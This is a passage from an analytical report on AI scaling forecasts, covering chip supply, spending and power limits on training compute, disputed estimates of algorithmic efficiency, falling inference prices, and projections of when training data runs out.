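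### Runs and the supply of chips

The largest runs cannot indefinitely grow faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (January 2026) estimated that total AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By late 2026, Epoch AI was giving a lower growth rate for a slightly different quantity, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. This had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. An average that includes 2023 is therefore a poor guide to current growth.

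Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, so the apparent slowdown may reflect a gap between chip generations. Sales of Google's own chips, called TPUs, are evidence against a slowdown. Broadcom, which helps design and supply them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that was 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, with twice the total computing power.

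Suppose the largest run uses 1% of the world's AI computing power. If runs grow 5 times a year and supply grows 2.5 times a year, that share doubles every year. It reaches 32% after five years, and the run would need the entire supply after 6.6 years. The gap between the two growth rates has to narrow before then, because companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers.

How soon a single training run would need the world's whole supply of computing power depends on whether runs keep getting longer. While run length grows 1.4-fold a year, the computing power a run needs at once grows only 3.6-fold a year, so its share of supply grows 1.43-fold a year and takes almost 13 years to go from 1% to 100%. Once run length stops growing, the share doubles every year. A higher starting share also shortens the time. In February 2025, the largest data centre had the capacity of 200,000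 H100s, about 3% of the world's total of perhaps 7 million. Starting from 3%, yearly doubling would exhaust the supply in five years.

Companies are closer to the limit than individual training runs are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. If the two start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world triples its own, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as chip production.

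### Spending and power

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar has bought 49% more computing each year. Multiplying the two (1.7 × 1.49) gives growth of 2.5 times a year, which matches the measured growth in the computing power of chips sold. If price-performance returned to its older growth rate of 32% a year, the same growth in spending would give only 2.2 times a year.

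OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than that. By its own figures, its data centres used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its newer chips also do more computing per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million, about a fourfold increase each year. Brockman, now the company's president, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's spending.

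The rest of the industry has less room to speed up. Total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep expanding, they would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings.

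If the leading developers had no more of other companies' chips to take over, world supply itself would have to grow fourfold each year. With price-performance rising 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. A slowdown would not stop progress, because companies would still add to their stock of chips for years even if spending stayed flat.

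Power is a more immediate constraint on individual sites. AI used more than 10 gigawatts worldwide in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and tens of gigawatts by July. The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt each. A site of that size takes about two years to build, so forecasters get some warning: a company that will need the capacity in 2028 must start building in 2026. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If nobody opens a larger one first, the capacity of the largest site will have grown by a factor of 2.2 a year from November 2026, compared with 3.3 a year since 2024.

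### Errors in outside estimates

All of these growth rates depend on outsiders knowing roughly how much compute each model took. This was easier to estimate in 2018, when developers published the details. Most leading companies now keep them secret, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. A fivefold trend that starts in 2020 is therefore based mainly on data from its first five years.

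Such a trend could easily fail to show a recent slowdown. If growth was 5 times a year, the 10,000-fold increase since 2020 would have taken until about September 2025. If the record then stayed flat until the end of 2026, growth over the seven years would average only 3.7 times a year. There is some sign of such a plateau, since no publicly known training cost had exceeded Grok 4's by July 2026.

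OpenAI's models had already departed from the trend by then. Newer and better models had normally taken more training compute than their predecessors, but Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. Reinforcement learning had become a better use of extra compute than a larger pretraining run, so OpenAI could make a more capable model with less compute in total.

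Reinforcement learning also makes a single total for training compute less informative. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, but that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would match pretraining within months and soon after use up the companies' entire computing capacity, so the growth could not continue much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic expected this growth to last no more than one or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). A forecast based only on pretraining would have missed the growth, but extrapolating it would have greatly overestimated what followed.

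In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. As backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is not low because Anthropic left out a stage of training.

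One of the replies shows how such an error can arise. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, had estimated that the initial training of Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and now thinks it may have taken a quarter of that. Nesov had based the first estimate partly on what Anthropic charges for the models' output, and had assumed training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit. Halving both the assumed speed and the number of chips gives the lower figure. Amodei and Hernandez had aimed to be within a factor of 2 or 3, but they could read the developers' papers.

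The disclosure is good evidence that capability is a poor guide to training compute. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Some of the most capable models of 2026 used less than a fiftieth of that amount. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for most of the recent gains.

The disclosure is much weaker evidence that the largest runs have stopped growing. It describes only "most" models, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic's biggest, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Todd had suggested earlier in the year that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic could not sustain, which the disclosure neither confirms nor rules out. The announcement also covers only released models, while 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the same announcement, describes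 three unreleased ones from August, September and November. Finally, it covers only one company. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said Anthropic does not know its competitors' figures and believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

Anthropic has also postponed a large pretraining run until January 2027 as part of its proposal that companies slow down frontier development. Nesov first expected a 2027 frontier model to take about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and now guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for this one. Chip supply, power and money all limit how fast training compute can grow, but Anthropic delayed this run by choice, and none of the published growth rates account for that.

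## Algorithmic efficiency: a trend whose rate is still disputed

Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better algorithms. Researchers can't look up how fast training methods improve, as they can the price of a chip, so they infer the rate by comparing models. Their central estimates of the yearly improvement in efficiency range from 1.6-fold to about 60-fold. Over five years, the lowest rate would make training ten times as efficient, and the highest nearly 800 million times.

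### How researchers infer the rate

Suppose one model needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a model released two years later needed 10^24. The newer methods needed a tenth of the compute, an efficiency gain of 3.2 times a year. To estimate a trend, a researcher fixes a level of performance and finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The rate is the slope of a line fitted to those models on a logarithmic chart of compute against release date.

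Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early estimate of this kind in 2020, using image recognition. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. This is equivalent to a 1.7-fold reduction each year.

Language models are harder to compare because they soon get nearly full marks on any one test and companies often keep training compute secret. For a 2024 study, Epoch AI therefore fitted a statistical model to the loss, size and date of 231 language models. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An 8-month halving time means that efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, and many forecasts have since used a rate of about 3-fold a year.

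The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But the companies with the best methods often also have the most compute, so it is hard to tell from the data which of the two produced a good model. Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with newer data also widened the confidence interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

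Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another approach. They merged the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share their methods and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement without better algorithms or data, a developer would have had to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

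That answer depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a rate of about a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. Statistical error within each generation widens the range to between 1 and 50.

### The 60-fold estimate

The highest estimate comes from a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, which Epoch AI includes in its survey of estimates. Using models released from 2023 to 2025, Scher fitted a separate line for each of a series of score thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The slopes implied efficiency gains of between 2 and 30,000 times a year. The median was 16 times a year, and an average that gave more weight to thresholds with better data was 57, which Scher rounded to 60.

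Scher measured how quickly developers can catch up to a level of capability that someone else has already reached. These developers can use the leading model to write training data for their own, and they know the goal is achievable. A company trying to go beyond the best existing model has neither advantage, so a forecast of frontier capability needs a different rate, probably a lower one.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe these models' developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and almost any later model looks efficient beside them. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that this part of the objection was wrong.

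Shah's broader objection is that a method that gives slopes between 2 and 30,000 is too sensitive to choices that should hardly matter, and this is harder to answer. Newer developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use, which makes their training look more efficient than it is. Even so, Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. Both started from a September 2025 DeepSeek model that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year some developer would match its score with 20 times less compute, and Shah predicted 13 times less.

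Two further estimates use very different evidence. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used the price of running models. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used results from a public competition in which entrants try to train a small model as fast as possible.

| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
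|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet at image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 15 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 180 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models at a given score, after removing hardware gains | 2024–2025 | 3 times | 240 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability score | Up to 2025 | 6 times | 7,800 times |
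| Scher | Training compute to catch up with a given score | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 1 million to 780 million times |
| Gundlach | Compute to train a small model to a given loss on fixed data | 2019–2026 | 1.6 times | 10 times |

Much of the disagreement comes from which gains each estimate counts. Gundlach's figure excludes gains from better data, because every entrant in the competition uses the same text. Epoch AI's 2024 figure excludes everything developers do after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Estimates based on benchmarks include some of those gains, along with any increase in scores from tuning models to the tests. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

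### Removing the innovations one at a time

Ho also points out that a rate of 10 times a year looks strange when applied to actual models. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by experiment. They trained small language models with modern methods, switched one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested five components:

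- the activation function, which sets how each unit of the network responds to its input
- the positional encoding, which records where each token stands in the text
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments to the parameters are at each stage of training
- the optimiser, the procedure that calculates those adjustments

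Most of the changes individually improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing an older type of network, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older network.

They took figures from other papers for three innovations that they could not test well. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these included, the total gain was only 76-fold, while Epoch AI's 2024 study implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

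### Gains that grow with scale

The experiments used very small models, and the gap could close if some innovations help large models more. The obvious candidate was the Transformer, a type of network introduced by Google researchers in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models. It relates the tokens in a passage to one another directly, whereas many earlier models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary.

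Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20 million for LSTMs. They then fitted curves to the part of the loss that more training can remove. With C as the training compute in FLOP, the results were:

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases. Setting the two expressions equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer, and the ratio of that compute to the Transformer's grows in proportion to C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4, from a factor of 6 at 10^15 FLOP to a factor of 15 at 10^16. A Transformer with older versions of four components gained almost as much from extra compute as a modern one, so the advantage from these smaller innovations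 did not grow in the same way.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute of a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. It has three parts:

3,360 ≈ 352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else)

The Transformer supplied 72% of the efficiency gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The total gain works out to 2.1 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate of the cumulative gain is 6.5 times larger. Better data or untested innovations might explain the difference.

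If this is right, much of the measured trend in efficiency is a by-product of the trend in compute. If a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, only larger, its efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs while staying at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Both measurements would be correct, but only the comparison with a current method shows whether anyone has found a better one.

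Forecasters therefore have another reason, besides the fact that experiments need compute, not to treat compute and efficiency as independent trends. If a shortage of chips or money stopped compute growth, part of the efficiency growth would stop too. Developers with little compute have also gained much less than the headline rates suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold over about a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from doubling every two years.

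The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the largest LSTM runs used only around 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to 100,000 times that much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured results at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total would be as low as 485 or as high as 36,000, rather than 3,360. Hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

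Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the problem is smaller for AI companies' own estimates, because they probably compare each new model with methods that are only months old. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the 2026 model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it had tried the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

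In that example, three-quarters of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, would remain without any growth in compute. The comparison with LSTMs gives a much lower share because it includes more than a decade of compute growth. Only the companies can provide the real numbers, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

### The Chinchilla correction

The factor of 3.7 in the 2023 total came from correcting a mistake. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text.

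In 2020, an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. With 100 times as much compute, a developer should make the model 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and text should grow equally, so each should increase 10 times in this example. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained to test it. The OpenAI team's result was wrong partly because the team experimented on small models and didn't count some of their parameters.

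The mistake wasted little compute at first. A formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived implies that a developer who followed the 2020 rule used about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times as much at the 2023 scale and 18 times as much at 10^24. The error was therefore hard to notice until training runs became large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the correction was worth 8 to 16 months of ordinary progress. A trend line fitted through those years includes that gain, so extending the line assumes similar gains will continue, even though developers can make this correction only once.

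### Better data

Most of these estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the progress credited to algorithms within the Transformer era. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter much larger collections, pay experts to write material and generate more with existing models. Epoch AI notes that the training-data supplier Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion, which suggests that AI companies think the data makes a substantial difference.

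Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute. The implied 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing larger model, so it raises catch-up estimates without showing that anyone could train a better frontier model with less compute.

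Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and model design separately. They took one published design and one published collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Training with the newest text was 12 times as efficient as with the oldest, while the newest design improved efficiency only 3.7-fold. Using both improved efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold total obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

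The experiment supports Millidge for small models, but there are good reasons not to apply the same ratio to large ones. The choice of text matters a great deal for a small model because it can absorb little. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force the developer to repeat what remains many times. Many design improvements also exist to keep very large training runs from failing, and a small test doesn't measure that benefit.

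The tests favour models trained on certain kinds of text. Models trained on one collection with plenty of computer code, patents and legal opinions scored worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based one, probably because the tests consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

The competition that Gundlach studied gives a lower estimate of data's contribution. Entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips, and the organisers publish the details of every record. With the training text held constant, efficiency improved about 30-fold from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026, or 1.6 times a year, as shown in the table. A rough allowance for data raises this to about 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year.

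But Gundlach doubts that most of the extra factor of 10 reflects better text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a small dataset, repeating it perhaps ten times or more, while later reproductions used fresh text throughout. Better text in the same quantity probably accounts for only a factor of 2 to 4. The rate of 1.6 could also be too high for frontier models, because some of the winning techniques work only at the competition's scale.

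Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute hardly grew, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models fits the same pattern. Data explains this better than scale does, since progress should have slowed when compute levelled off if efficiency improved mainly through growing compute. Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation, and neither the pretraining experiments nor the competition covers it. Better selection of existing text also has a limit, since most of the collections that Patel and Han tested came from the same archive of web pages.

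### Steady progress and large steps

In their reconstruction, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, rather than to the steady flow of improvements that an annual rate suggests. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated a smaller contribution from the Transformer, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. If most of the gain comes from a few large advances, a five-year forecast based on the average rate assumes that another will arrive in time to sustain that rate.

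Studies of older algorithms have found both steady and uneven progress. Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields, including chess programs and the factoring of large numbers, found mostly small improvements that formed fairly smooth curves. She also found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's 2021 study of 113 families of algorithms found much more uneven progress. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously.

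Grace largely measured the performance of working programs, which programmers can keep refining, while Sherry and Thompson counted reductions in the number of steps an algorithm needs in theory. Such reductions are rarer, and their benefit, like the Transformer's advantage, is often greater on larger problems.

AI companies seem to make both small and large improvements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that they regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and very occasionally 10-fold, and guessed that the total was about 4-fold a year. Eight 1.2-fold improvements would be enough to reach that total. One large improvement, the reasoning model, came after the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. According to Epoch AI's survey, early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training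 compute.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, finds Amodei's figure hard to believe, because 4-fold a year for seven years would be a factor of 16,000. Byrnes suspects the figure includes some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. They may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, although outsiders have already counted this as growth in compute. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, puts improvements to the core learning method since 2018 at less than 10-fold beyond the Transformer and Chinchilla, or about 30% a year.

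A recent reproduction of GPT-2 provides a rough check. Training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019, and in early 2026 a small program called nanochat matched it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that this could break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. If the hardware figure is about right, the other factors together improved 100-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.9 a year. That is well below Amodei's figure, though a test on a model as small as GPT-2 would not show any gains that appear only at large scale.

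### The falling price of a given performance

The price of using AI has fallen faster than, by most estimates, the compute needed to train it. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report by Roodman and Bye (2026), puts this at four times the pace at which DNA sequencing became cheaper.

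In individual cases, the price of a given level of performance can fall much faster than average. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites a test of PhD-level science on which OpenAI's o3 scored 75% in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell about 725-fold in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year, which is six times the average pace.

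These figures measure the price of running a model, not training efficiency. That price falls when chips get cheaper, when sellers accept lower margins and when developers get the same performance from a smaller model. A forecaster who mistook 13-fold a year for the growth in training efficiency would project a 370,000-fold gain over five years, compared with 180-fold at Epoch AI's 2024 rate.

*The Price of Progress* tries to separate these causes. From April 2024 to late 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues removed the effect of changing margins by looking only at open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition keeps their prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3-fold a year.

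That result does not directly confirm Epoch AI's 2.8-fold and Amodei's 4-fold, because, as Byrnes points out, it concerns the use of models and those figures concern training. Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers pass the abilities of ever better large models on to small ones. The rate at which prices fell also varied with the level of performance, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest scores on the same science test to 31-fold for the highest.

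The two kinds of efficiency can move in opposite directions. A developer who expects heavy use can train a smaller model on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Training then takes more compute than needed to reach the same loss, but each later use takes less. Patel and Han say frontier models may be trained on up to 100 times the recommended amount of text.

Bills have not fallen either, even though a given level of performance has become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a benchmark on newly released models had stayed level or risen, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Testing some models on one set of software tasks cost thousands of dollars. Buyers can therefore budget for prices to keep falling 13-fold a year only if they are content with today's performance.

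## Data supply: a predicted shortage and what happened as it approached

Larger models need more text to learn from, and people have written only a limited amount. Forecasters predicted dates by which training sets would have to stop growing.

### Finding where the lines cross

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the amount of text in existence with the size of the largest training sets. They estimated the amount of text in several ways, including from the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from the number of internet users. Their estimates ranged from about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words.

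Developers preferred better text than the average web page, so Villalobos and colleagues separately estimated the stock of books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia, computer code and filtered web pages. They put this high-quality stock at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

The largest training set in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and training sets were doubling every 15.8 months, or growing 1.69-fold a year. The stock of high-quality text was 4.5 times the size of that training set but was growing by 4% to 5% a year, so the ratio was shrinking by a factor of 1.69 / 1.045 = 1.62 a year. At that rate, the largest training set would match the stock after 3.1 years, in late 2025. The full model, which used a probability distribution for each quantity, gave a median exhaustion date of mid-2024, and the published headline was "before 2026". Lower-quality text would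 last until between 2030 and 2050.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) did not predict that AI progress would stop. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary published at the same time, they reported a poll of their own team that gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They expected developers to find ways to use less data once it became scarce, because nobody had yet had much reason to try.

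### A stock thirty times larger

In April 2024 Stanford's AI Index repeated the old forecast and warned that companies could run out of text within months. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that the forecasters had already changed their minds by then. In June, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable text at 300 trillion tokens in *Will we run out of data?*, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

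The estimated stock grew mainly because developers found they could make more use of existing text, and hardly at all because of newly written text. The 2022 estimate assumed that about half of a good training set must come from curated sources such as books. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Other experiments showed that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

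The crossing date is easy to reproduce. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year, while the amount of text online was growing by about 7%. The ratio of stock to training set was therefore shrinking by a factor of 2.4 / 1.07 = 2.24 a year. At that rate, it would fall from 20 to 1 in 3.7 years, by the end of 2027.

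By the same arithmetic, the size of the stock has little effect on the date of the crossing. Doubling the stock delays the crossing by only ten months, and the 30-fold revision, from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, delayed it by about four years. The growth rate of training sets matters more. If they grew at the 2022 rate of 1.69-fold a year, the crossing would move from the end of 2027 to late 2030.

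Villalobos and colleagues also projected the growth of training sets from compute. At six operations per parameter per token, the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best number of tokens D for a compute budget C:

D = √(20/6 × C)

With 5 × 10^28 FLOP of training compute (C), the recommended dataset (D) is about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. Since D grows with the square root of C, fivefold yearly growth in compute implies 2.2-fold yearly growth in data, close to the measured 2.4. But developers often train on more data than the rule recommends, to make the finished model cheaper to run. If they used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, datasets would reach the size of the stock a year earlier. At 100 times, they would have reached it in 2025.

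### Training sets since the forecast

Developers of open-weight models often disclose how many tokens they trained on. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists these figures up to February 2026. For later models, The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* page gives more than 35 trillion. The forecast column starts from Llama 3's 15 trillion and grows 2.4-fold a year.

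| Date | Model | Disclosed tokens | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | 22 trillion |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 36 trillion |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | 75 trillion |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 86 trillion |
| June 2026 | LongCat-2.0 | 35 trillion | 100 trillion |

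The forecast was almost exactly right for a year. Then the largest disclosed training sets stopped growing, and by June 2026 the forecast was almost three times too high. Epoch AI's *Dataset size trend* reports faster growth for language models, 3.7-fold a year, but its data go back to 2010, when training sets were tiny. Training sets grew about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Qwen3 in 2025.

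One entry in Epoch AI's data suggests that someone has used half the stock, but the evidence is weak. The entry lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI has not disclosed a figure. Epoch may have divided the model's estimated training compute by six times the number of parameters it uses per token, which gives about 150 trillion. If so, the estimate counts any compute used for reinforcement learning as though it had been used for training on existing text.

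The plateau may have little to do with a shortage of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining it took about 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The formula above gives an optimal training set of under 6 trillion tokens for that much compute, and DeepSeek used almost six times as many. The formula is only a rough guide here because it is for models that use all their parameters on every token, but a developer worried about running out of text would be unlikely to use so much.

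The companies with the most compute publish no such figures, and some open-weight developers have stopped publishing them. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes that Moonshot did not disclose the number of tokens for Kimi K3, its largest model. Token counts are also not quite comparable across models, because developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a Korean-English model, gives 12.5 trillion tokens using the model's own tokenizer, but the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the others tested. About 70% of that text came from collections that Nvidia had already assembled, so adding up different developers' totals would count much of the same text repeatedly.

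### Repeating text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on varying amounts of repeated text. They found that the value of each further pass declines exponentially. If U is the number of unique tokens and r is the number of passes after the first, the repeated text is worth about as much as this amount of fresh text:

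U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

Four passes over the same text are about as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much text, so up to that point repeated text is almost as good as new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.6 times as much text, and the limit is 16.4 times, however many passes are made.

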